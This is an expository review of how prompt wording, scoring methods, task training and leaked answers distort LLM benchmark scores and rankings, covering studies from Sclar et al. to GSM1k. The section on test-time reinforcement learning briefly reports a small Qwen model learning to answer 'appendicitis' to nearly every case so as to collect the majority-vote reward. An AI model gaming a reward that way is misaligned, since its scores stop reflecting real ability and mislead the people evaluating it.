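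Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts. They wrote rules for varying the punctuation after a label, the capital letters, the spacing and the numbering of options. For each of 53 classification tasks, they drew ten layouts at random and tested several models with one or five solved examples in the prompt. The gap between the best and worst layout had a median of 7.5 accuracy points and exceeded 70 points on several tasks. On a task that involves sorting short passages into four types of stereotype, one model's accuracy rose from 4.3% to 82.6% when a space replaced the colon after the labels "passage" and "answer". Guessing among the four types would score far higher than 4.3%, so the colon must have pushed the model towards particular wrong answers.

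A layout that suited one model often did not suit another. Sclar and colleagues compared the 13-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of LLaMA-2. When one version led by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% probability that the other would lead by at least two points under a different layout. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions.

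In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write about 200 rewordings of each instruction for 25 tasks, then checked them by hand and removed about one in eight as incorrect. They also used tasks with human-written paraphrases, and in total the study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test instances. One task asks for a word without a given letter. Flan-T5-XL, a Google model, succeeded 19% of the time when told to write a word that "excludes" the letter and 81% when told to write one that "lacks" it. The same substitution lowered the score of the smaller Flan-T5-Large from 54% to 12%. These percentages appear to be fractions of 26, one item per letter of the alphabet, so the larger model went from 5 letters to 21, which is too large a change to attribute to chance even on so few items.

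The wording of the instruction also changed how models ranked. On one reasoning task, a version of T0 came first of 11 models under one instruction and ninth under another. On 15 of the 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found at least one pair of instructions that reversed the order of most pairs of models. These are worst cases, picked from thousands of possible pairs of instructions per task, but they show how much an unlucky choice of instruction could distort a ranking.

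Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (*When Benchmarks are Targets*, 2024) tested 11 open models on MMLU under more than 22 settings and saw models move by up to eight places in the ranking. In one experiment, they put every correct answer in the same position. Llama-2-7B scored 41.8% zero-shot on the original test, 66.4% when the correct answer was always A, and 23.4% when it was always D. The model was evidently biased towards the letter A. Replacing the letters with rare symbols also changed the ranking, as did scoring each option's text without showing the model the full list of options.

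Small changes to the instruction had much less effect. When Alzahrani and colleagues deleted the subject from the opening line, or ended the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", the ranking of models hardly changed. The Harness prompt had also lacked the subject line, so this result is further evidence that the scoring method was the main reason LLaMA lost points.

### Mean, best and spread

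A score under one prompt is a single draw from the scores that other reasonable prompts would have produced. If s(p) is a model's score with prompt p, and a tester tries n prompts, three summaries are useful:

mean = [s(p₁) + s(p₂) + … + s(pₙ)] / n

best = the largest of s(p₁), …, s(pₙ)

spread = the largest of these scores minus the smallest

Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions under five prompts and scores 71%, 68%, 66%, 63% and 57%. The mean is 65%, and the spread between the best and worst scores is 14 points. The standard error of a 65% score on 1,000 questions is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000), or about 1.5 points. If the five prompts were equally good and each had its own random sample of 1,000 questions, the spread would be about 3.5 points on average. Using the same questions for every prompt would normally make it smaller. The 14-point spread is therefore mostly a real effect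 of the prompts.

Adding questions would not remove the differences in score caused by prompt wording. With 14,042 questions, as in MMLU, the standard error falls to 0.4 points, but the five prompts would still give scores about 14 points apart. A leaderboard that reports 71% with a margin only for sampling error leaves out prompt wording, the larger source of uncertainty.

The best score and the spread also tend to grow with the number of prompts tried, but the mean does not. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 layouts would widen the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Part of this growth is due to chance. Mizrahi and colleagues tested each instruction on 100 questions, where the standard error can reach 5 points. With that standard error, the best of 200 equally good instructions, each tested on a separate set of 100 questions, would score about 14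 points above the average by chance.

Some gaps are too wide to be explained this way. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-7B-Instruct scored 74% with its best instruction but averaged 17% across all the instructions. Reporting only the best score would give a very different impression of the model than reporting only the average.

### Choosing a prompt without a validation set

With a validation set, a developer can try many prompts, keep the best one and then measure it once on the test set. The test questions played no part in the choice, so the final score is a fair estimate of how that prompt performs. Developers can't do this with a test-only benchmark. ZeroSCROLLS has too few validation examples, and many test-only benchmarks have none.

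A developer could instead submit all five prompts in the example above and report the best test score, 71%. This fits the prompt to the hidden answers, so it would probably score lower on a new sample of questions. GLUE's submission limits reduced the same danger.

Few-shot testing had a similar but less visible problem. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that Brown and colleagues had tried different phrasings for GPT-3 on validation data. Scores described as few-shot could therefore depend on many more labelled examples than the prompt contained. Perez and colleagues tested how well a developer could choose a prompt with only five labelled examples in total.

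Perez and colleagues tested two methods of choosing a prompt. They applied them to nine models, the largest of them GPT-3, and to 41 types of fact, such as where a person was born, with about 12 candidate prompts for each type. In cross-validation, the developer puts four of five examples in the prompt, records the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for the fifth, and repeats this with each example held out in turn. In minimum description length, the model predicts each example from those before it. With either method, the developer keeps the prompt that makes the correct answers most probable.

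The chosen prompts scored five to seven points below the best available ones and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation picked the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. For most models, the chosen prompt had only about a 56% chance of beating an average one. Comparing the chosen prompts with the best is somewhat harsh, because Perez and colleagues identified the best prompt by its accuracy on held-out examples, which includes some luck. This doesn't affect the 56% figure, which compares the chosen prompt with an average one.

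In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, Schick and Schütze replied that a prompt-based method can do well without a validation set if its designers configure it properly. Their evidence comes from PET, which combines written instructions with fine-tuning on a few examples. This is a good answer to general pessimism about few-shot learning, but it helps little with zero-shot testing, where the tester has no labelled examples and cannot change the model's weights.

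Someone running a zero-shot test can still fix a prompt before seeing any scores, or write several prompts and report the mean or median score, as the developers of T0 did. They can also tune the prompt on a related public dataset, such as the SCROLLS training sets, but then the prompt benefits from the training data that ZeroSCROLLS was designed to do without, even though the model itself does not.

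### One prompt for every model, or the best for each

Most benchmarks give every model the same prompt. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) defends this practice because developers had been reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompting, which made the scores hard to compare. Stanford ran every model with simple, standard prompts and published all the prompts and predictions. A fixed prompt takes little work, and it stops a company from gaining points by putting more effort into the wording than its rivals do.

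Even when every model gets the same prompt, its layout favours some models by accident. Sclar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the layouts that suit different models. The official wording may also produce unusually high scores. Mizrahi and colleagues compared the original instructions for ten tasks with paraphrases on four OpenAI models. The originals beat the estimated average in 72.5% of cases, and for the oldest model, davinci, they added 21 points on average.

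For a company that will build one product around one prompt and can tune it, Mizrahi and colleagues recommend reporting each model's score with its own best prompt, but advise checking that prompt on fresh samples. For developers who present a new general model, they recommend the mean score across prompts, since users will phrase requests in many ways. The mean is the better choice for a test-only benchmark with private references, because such a benchmark has no fresh labelled samples and usually aims to measure general models.

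Testing ten prompts on ZeroSCROLLS would mean processing every long document ten times. For the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues reduced the computation by drawing an instruction at random for each test question and scoring the whole set together. They repeated this 20 times, but even a single pass estimates the mean over all the instructions, with about as much computation as testing one. An organiser could distribute test files with the instructions already mixed in this way, so developers would have no single wording to tune against.

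### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the answers by the usual rigid rules, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer letters or matching words. They also scored them with a judge, a language model that reads the question, the reference and the reply and decides whether the reply is correct. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the rigid rule. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points under that rule and half a point with the judge.

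The table gives the average correlation between the model rankings under different templates. A value of 1 means every template ranks the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Rigid scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
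| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The NarrativeQA result fits the ZeroSCROLLS finding that word overlap penalised GPT-4 for answering in full sentences. If one prompt elicits a phrase and another a sentence, the F1 score changes even though the model's reading ability has not. On MATH, the rankings were just as stable with a rule-based scorer that recognises algebraically equivalent answers as they were with the judge, so a judge isn't always necessary.

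Two results limit the argument. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation among the four models was still only 0.50 when the judge did the scoring. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Changing the template changed whether the answer was correct for 27% of the questions overall and 48% of those from GPQA. These gains and losses largely cancel out in the total, so better scoring makes a benchmark average much more reliable than any individual answer.

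A judge model also needs a prompt, and its wording can change the judge's decisions. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges pairs of instructions that asked for the same decision in different words. They compared how often each judge's answers differed between the two wordings with how often they differed when an identical prompt was repeated. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by far the most when judges rated the coherence of summaries from one to five. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), changing the template reversed the judge's usual preference between two responses in 5 of 20 cases, though the sample was small.

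Checking an answer against a reference is easier than rating its quality. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that ten reasoning models were 96.5% accurate on average at marking 600 question–answer pairs, though the choice of judge still made a difference. So for short factual answers, replacing word matching with a judge should remove more error than it adds. The case for using a judge is weaker for summaries, which the judge must rate. A private server at least lets the organisers apply the same judge and judging prompt to every entry.

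### Sensitivity on tasks that models have mastered

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) give a different reason to worry less. They argue that sensitivity fades as models master a task. They ran nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, under 24 combinations of paraphrase, number of solved examples, random noise and temperature (which controls randomness in the output). They counted a model as consistent on an example only if all 24 answers agreed. Average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency between model–dataset pairs. On IMDB, where models judge whether film reviews are favourable, accuracy was 95–97% and consistency 81–94%.

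Some of this relationship between accuracy and consistency is arithmetic, since a model that is nearly always right has few chances to contradict itself. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues allowed for this with a baseline in which each of the 24 answers is correct independently. A model with 97% accuracy would then get all 24 right with a probability of 0.97²⁴, or 48%, and the real models did far better. But a model that always fails on the same few difficult reviews would also beat this baseline easily, so beating it doesn't show that mastering the task makes a model less sensitive to wording.

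Models with similar accuracy can differ in consistency. On BoolQ, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy but were consistent on 78% and 56% of the examples, respectively. The study included no closed models. Every prompt contained two or four solved examples, so the study provides little direct evidence about zero-shot tests.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. *Brittlebench*, their paper, reports zero-shot results for models including two commercial ones from 2025. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the benchmarks.

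| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Spaces, quotation marks or new lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Reworded question | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

A careful tester wouldn't put typos in a prompt, so the other three rows are more relevant to benchmark scores. In those rows, Claude Opus 4.5 lost less than two points at most, while the small Llama model lost more than 20 points to stray punctuation and spacing. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its loss of 5.7 points on reworded questions may not apply at its normal settings. Having Claude reason step by step before answering helped only slightly, reducing its average drop on three kinds of word-level damage from 2.8 points to 2.4.

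A single change to the prompt also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Many of these must have been swaps between adjacent models, because the old and new rankings still had a correlation of about 0.9 for the milder changes. The correlation fell to between 0.63 and 0.67 for changes involving quotation marks and new lines.

The two studies appear to disagree about mastered tasks, but both findings can hold. Romanou and colleagues found that on MMLU, a relatively old exam, more than half of the variation in whether models answered correctly came from changes to the prompt. They attribute this to saturation, which is when a benchmark no longer separates the best models. The effect of wording may shrink as models improve while the differences between the models shrink faster. A two-point prompt effect that hardly matters when the leading models are 20 points apart can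 change their order when they are one point apart.

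## Practice on similar tasks before a zero-shot test

Task training means training a model on tasks similar to those in a benchmark, without using the benchmark's test items. Withholding a training set does not prevent this, because any developer can collect similar examples, such as thousands of multiple-choice questions like those in ZeroSCROLLS. Keeping the reference answers private does not prevent it either, because developers do not need those answers to train on similar tasks.

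Developers can also train a model on similar tasks deliberately, beyond the accidental practice that web text provides. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes selecting pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Comparing every document with every example would take too much computation, so a small classifier learns to recognise the best-matching documents, and the developer keeps the top-scoring 10% of the text. Developers can still test a model zero-shot after training it on this text.

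### Datasets from before and after a model's training data

*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) looks for the effect of such practice by comparing models' results on datasets released before and after their developers stopped collecting training data. Models are very unlikely to have been trained on the newer datasets, so if they do well on the older ones and badly on newer ones of similar difficulty, practice is a likely reason.

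They tested 12 models, from the original GPT-3 to Meta's LLaMA and two chat models derived from it, on 16 classification datasets that included BoolQ and WNLI. Of the 192 model-dataset pairs, 136 had a dataset released before the model's training data ended, and 56 had one released after. For each pair, they checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common label. Models beat it significantly more often on the older datasets, both zero-shot and few-shot.

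Li and Flanigan also prompted the models to write out training examples for each task, and took success as a sign that a model had seen some. Of the 56 pairs with newer datasets, 51 showed no sign of practice. The model beat the majority baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of those 51.

The GPT-3 model davinci-002 scored higher on average than its predecessor, davinci-001, on datasets from before 2021, but lower on later ones. If davinci-002 were simply better at following instructions, its average should have been higher on both groups.

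Evidence from the training data is less consistent. Vicuna and Alpaca are both chat models derived from LLaMA. Vicuna's fine-tuning data included 33 examples of a GLUE inference task, and it scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA on that task. Alpaca's included eight examples of judging film reviews, and it scored 14.6 points higher than LLaMA on that task. But Alpaca also gained 24.2 points on a dataset for which Li and Flanigan found no examples, so a gain alone doesn't prove that a model was trained on examples of the task.

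Li and Flanigan left out two tasks known to be difficult for language models, and found no relation between the release dates of the remaining datasets and the accuracy of fine-tuned models on them. This is evidence against the obvious objection that newer datasets are harder. The mix of models in the 51 pairs is a more serious problem. Four models had training data that ended by 2020, and they account for 28 of the 56 pairs with the seven datasets from 2021 or later. Three of the four had no instruction tuning and may have failed because they didn't understand the prompt. The extraction test removed five pairs, all involving OpenAI's later and stronger models. Such models might have been able to invent a plausible example from a description of the task, and Li and Flanigan did not require the example to match a real one.

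The one-in-51 result therefore mostly describes weak models and is poor evidence that language models in general fail at unfamiliar tasks. FLAN had improved on whole groups of tasks that its developers left out of its instruction tuning. The date comparison makes it likely that practice raised many early zero-shot scores, but it doesn't show by how much.

### Giving every model the same practice

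Researchers rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, and searching for signs of practice on similar tasks misses much of it. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) avoid the search by giving every model the same large amount of practice and then comparing the models again. If one model's lead came from practice that the others lacked, the lead should disappear.

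Their study had five steps:

1. They tested 56 base models, which have had no separate instruction tuning or chat training, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion weights.
2. They estimated the compute used to pretrain each model, meaning the number of arithmetic operations, as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens.
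3. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, and estimated the average lead of the newer ones at equal compute. From about that date, developers' technical reports begin to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining.
4. They fine-tuned all the models on the same data, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.
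5. They tested the models again and estimated the lead a second time.

The estimate comes from fitting this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − log c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, and r is the accuracy from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until compute reaches c, then rises with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older models with the same compute.

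Besides the two main benchmarks, the table includes ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag (a test of common sense), both rewritten in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The figures are in percentage points, and none of the gaps in the last column is statistically significant.

| Benchmark | Lead of newer models as released | Size of the gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
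| ARC-Challenge, rewritten | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, rewritten | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning than newer ones, which suggests that the newer models had already done much of this practice. The fine-tuning also changed the rankings on GSM8K, where models moved by 7.7 places on average and one moved by 21.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then tested whether their procedure could remove an advantage that they had created themselves. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data, and the copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These gaps were slightly larger than the newer models' lead over the older ones. When they then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

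The rewritten benchmarks help to show that the newer models' practice had mainly made them better at answering multiple-choice questions. Testers normally score ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag by the probability that a model gives each answer, without listing the options in the prompt. Newer models had no significant lead when scored that way, but they did when the prompt listed four options and asked for a letter. On MMLU, their lead almost vanished when the prompt no longer listed the options. If the newer models had memorised MMLU's questions, they should have kept some of their lead in either format, and they would have had no reason to do better on the rewritten versions of the other two benchmarks.

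All these tests were few-shot, with at least five solved examples in the prompt, and these examples evidently didn't make up for missing practice. A zero-shot prompt has no solved examples, so practice may well have a larger effect on zero-shot scores.

Models with more compute still scored higher after heavy fine-tuning, and on MMLU the equation fitted the scores better than before, so fine-tuning did not simply make all models alike. However, fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems may also teach mathematics. An older model that catches up on GSM8K may therefore have lacked the skill itself and not just familiarity with the task. The MMLU result is easier to interpret because the practice questions came from other benchmarks and amounted to about 30 million tokens, which is unlikely to teach a model much about MMLU's 57 subjects.

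### What happened to sudden jumps in ability

Researchers have noticed that on some benchmarks, including MMLU, models score no better than guessing until they reach a certain size, and then improve quickly. They call this emergence. It makes the performance of future models hard to predict, because the scores of smaller models show no sign of the coming improvement.

Practice moved the jump in MMLU scores to much smaller models. Among models from before November 2023, scores began to rise at a pretraining compute of about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly that of Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. After fine-tuning on 6,400 practice questions, the rise began at 5.6 × 10²¹ operations. After 64,000 questions, it began at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times less compute than without practice and roughly that of a Pythia model with 410 million weights. Scores also rose more linearly with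 the logarithm of compute, which explained 95% of their variation instead of 63%. This suggests that many small models had learned some of the answers but could not give them in the required form.

An earlier explanation was that the jumps came from the scoring method. Accuracy does not change when a model raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 20%, so steady progress may not show up until the right answer becomes the most likely one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried a score that does reflect such progress, and the jump on MMLU remained.

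Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, independently found the same shift. They fine-tuned versions of the open model OpenLLaMA saved at different points in training, and with more fine-tuning examples, weaker models scored above chance. In some cases, they could use this pattern to predict where the jump would occur from models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. The fine-tuned models still had a jump, but it came earlier. This is compatible with Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' description of emergence as gradually disappearing with practice, because once the jump has moved below the smallest model in a study, the remaining scores look like a smooth rise.

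### Agreement between benchmarks

If unequal practice distorts rankings, it should distort them differently on each benchmark, since developers give their models different practice. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 open models with up to 14 billion weights and 24 benchmarks, including BoolQ, GSM8K and several GLUE tasks. They ranked the models zero-shot as released, then fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training set, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and ranked them again.

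They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 means that they agree on the order of a pair of models no more often than they disagree. The average τ over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 before the fine-tuning to 0.76 after it. Leaving ties aside, this means that the share of model pairs whose order two benchmarks agreed on rose from 76% to 88% on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even benchmarks in the same subject had disagreed before the fine-tuning. The τ between GSM8K and the other mathematics benchmark rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

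Zhang and colleagues give good evidence that fine-tuning revealed this agreement rather than created it. They measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. For base models, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average τ of 0.78), so the adjusted rankings reflect something already present in the base models. For instruction-tuned models the average τ was only 0.51, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to instruction tuning making models worse at predicting general text.

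However, benchmarks can agree without being accurate. After the fine-tuning, a single factor, which rose with pretraining compute, explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. Benchmarks that all rank models roughly by compute will agree with each other, but they are little help in judging which of two similar-sized models is better at medicine or grammar. The choice of benchmarks also favoured the method somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues excluded six candidates that showed anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve.

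Their method also needs training data, which a test-only benchmark doesn't provide. They recommend that future benchmarks include training data, but ZeroSCROLLS did not. A tester could apply the method to the six ZeroSCROLLS tasks that have training sets in SCROLLS, but not to the hotel-review or shuffled-chapter tasks.

### Practice without a training set

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) offer a way to prepare models equally without a training set. They replace supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce supplied answers, with reinforcement learning, which has the model write its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely.

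In the first stage, the model practises on a single question with a known answer. It writes 32 attempts at a time, and the correct ones earn a reward. This teaches the model the basic form of the task, such as where to put the final answer. In the second stage, the model practises on the benchmark's test questions without their reference answers. It again writes 32 attempts at each question, and the most common final answer counts as correct. If 20 of the 32 attempts end in "12", those 20 earn the reward, whether or not 12 is right.

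Wang and Heckel avoided supervised fine-tuning partly because many benchmarks have no suitable training set. AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers often use as a test, has no official training set, and the training questions distributed with MMLU are largely about reading comprehension.

Wang and Heckel also found supervised fine-tuning unstable for reasoning tasks. When they fine-tuned the same small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. A likely reason is that training examples for reasoning tasks contain worked solutions as well as answers, and these solutions differ in length, style and quality. The model therefore learns a particular way of working along with the form of the task, and some models may benefit from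 this more than others. A model learns much less about how to work from a multiple-choice example whose answer is only a letter. When Wang and Heckel used their own method and changed only the single example in the first stage, accuracy varied by less than one point.

The method had much the same effect on rankings as supervised practice. The correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The method also shrank the reported benefits of training models to reason. In published scores, a 7-billion-weight Qwen mathematics model trailed versions trained further for reasoning by 27 points on average, but this gap almost vanished after practice. In an extreme case, a Llama model scored 0.6% on MATH500 and a version trained for reasoning scored 50.0%. After the two-stage practice, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. Some of the lead can be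 real, though, as a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, stayed ahead after every model had practised.

On a clinical benchmark with no training set, a 1-billion-parameter Google model's accuracy at choosing the right diagnosis rose from 21.9% to 42.3%. The method needs its first stage to work on this benchmark. Without that stage, a small Qwen model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25.0%. The reward was for matching the majority answer, so the model could earn it in full by giving the same answer to every case.

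Wang and Heckel checked whether training on the test questions caused overfitting by training on half of MATH500 and testing on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the benefit was not confined to the questions used in training. But the training may have improved the models' mathematics as well as their familiarity with the task. A rise from 0.6% to 40.5% must come largely from familiarity with the task, since a model that could do no mathematics would have no useful majority answer to learn from. The cause of smaller gains is much less clear.

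The method suits benchmarks with public questions and private gold references, because it needs only one reference. On GSM8K it took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, compared with 32 times for supervised fine-tuning. But it requires answers that can match exactly. It could work for the multiple-choice questions in ZeroSCROLLS, but not for the summaries, since no two summaries of a report are identical. Wang and Heckel exclude computer code for a similar reason.

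### The model as shipped or after equal practice

Giving every model the same practice partly restores GLUE's approach, but the tester now chooses the data and the procedure, so developers can't gain an advantage by finding extra examples, the way some did with WNLI. Using training sets also brings back some old problems. The 24 benchmarks in the study by Zhang and colleagues include MNLI, a GLUE task whose hypotheses were written by crowd workers, and models fine-tuned on it can again learn those workers' habits. Because every model has the same opportunity to do so, this distorts the ranking less than it distorts what the scores mean.

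A made-up example shows how the two measures can disagree. Models A and B answer the same 500 questions, but only Model A has been trained on many similar tasks. Suppose this training corrects the form of Model A's answers and changes nothing else.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right in substance | 375 | 410 |
| Of these, marked wrong for their form | 15 | 110 |
| Score as shipped | 360 of 500, or 72% | 300 of 500, or 60% |
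| Score after equal practice | 375 of 500, or 75% | 410 of 500, or 82% |

Model A leads by 12 points before practice and trails by seven afterward. Practice has reversed the order of real models too. On Natural Questions Open, a set of factual questions, Zhang and colleagues ranked the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model 23rd before fine-tuning and Qwen1.5-14B 50th, just behind a GPT-2 model from 2019. After equal fine-tuning, the Qwen model ranked 14th and the Pythia model 33rd.

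Supporters of equal practice regard the second score as the fair one. LM-Harmony, a leaderboard built on the method of Zhang and colleagues, compares Model A to a weaker student who crammed for the test and Model B to a stronger one who did not prepare. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that testers should give every model task training, because nobody can reliably detect or forbid it. They compare it to altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers did not ban such training afterwards, and it became common among athletes.

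In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) treat a leaderboard as a game in which the organiser sets the rules and developers then decide how much effort to put into raising their scores. Each model has an underlying quality that nobody observes directly. Chen and colleagues prove that under ordinary testing the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that some developer can always do better by changing only its own effort. Developers therefore keep chasing small gains. If the organiser tunes every model before testing it, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality. The proof assumes that such a single quality exists, which people who value models for different strengths would dispute.

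One argument for testing models as shipped is that it measures what users get. Someone who puts these 500 questions to the two models today gets 360 usable answers from Model A and 300 from Model B. Most users will never fine-tune a model, so any ability that B would show only after fine-tuning doesn't help them. Instruction tuning is itself practice on tasks, and a test that cancelled its effects would ignore much of what makes a chat model useful. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that "an unfair advantage for some may be the feature of others". Zhang and colleagues recommend ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to use, and equal practice for choosing a model to adapt.

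This defence works only if the practice also helps with what users ask. Learning to give a short answer on request helps with almost any task, but learning patterns specific to one benchmark may not. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy on the other half rose by about 20 points, as much as on the half it had practised. On TrueDetective, a benchmark they chose as similar, accuracy did not improve. However, Olmo 3 scored only 28% on TrueDetective to begin with, and guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to register a gain. Still, if benchmark practice often transfers this poorly, Model A's 12-point lead would shrink or vanish on users' own questions, and the score as shipped would mislead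 them.

Which score to use depends on the decision. A company choosing an open model to fine-tune should compare scores after each model has had equal practice on similar tasks, and so should anyone claiming that a new training method has made models more capable. A person choosing a chat model to use unchanged should compare scores for the models as released, preferably on tasks that developers had no reason to train them on. Outsiders usually have only as-released scores for the leading commercial models, because they cannot freely train those models.

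## How much leaked answers raise scores

A model that has read a benchmark's questions and answers may score well by recalling the answers. GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, is especially vulnerable to this because anyone can download its answers. TensorFlow's catalogue lists 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. In one problem, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the model must work out how many pages he writes in a year. If the model answers 624, we can't tell from the number alone whether it calculated the answer or remembered it.

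*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compares models' scores on GSM8K, a public test, with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style. Scale AI, a company that supplies human-written data to AI developers, created GSM1k and kept it unpublished. A model that has learned arithmetic should do about equally well on both tests, but one that has memorised GSM8K should do worse on GSM1k.

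### Building and checking the private twin

Scale hired American annotators and spent about $180,000 on the project. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a set number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Scale threw out the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed this step and 1,375 passed a final audit. Zhang and colleagues dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because language models make more mistakes with large numbers.

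Three checks compared GSM1k with GSM8K. Nineteen annotators tried to pick out one GSM1k problem placed among four from GSM8K. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes and averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, scored almost the same on both tests.

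These checks make a large mismatch unlikely but could easily miss a small one. The timed test covered only about 60 solved problems from each set and measured speed more than accuracy. The old models are a poor gauge of difficulty because they could solve very few problems. In the first version of the study, from May 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported scores of 5.9% on GSM8K and 5.6% on GSM1k for GPT-NeoX-20B. A test could become much harder without lowering such a score by much.

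### The gap between the two scores

The gap is a model's score on GSM8K minus its score on GSM1k. Every prompt contained five solved examples from GSM8K's training set, so this was a few-shot test. The table gives percentages from the paper's final version (November 2024), along with the gap from the May version.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap, November | Gap, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
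| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 51.9 | 47.6 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 9.8 |
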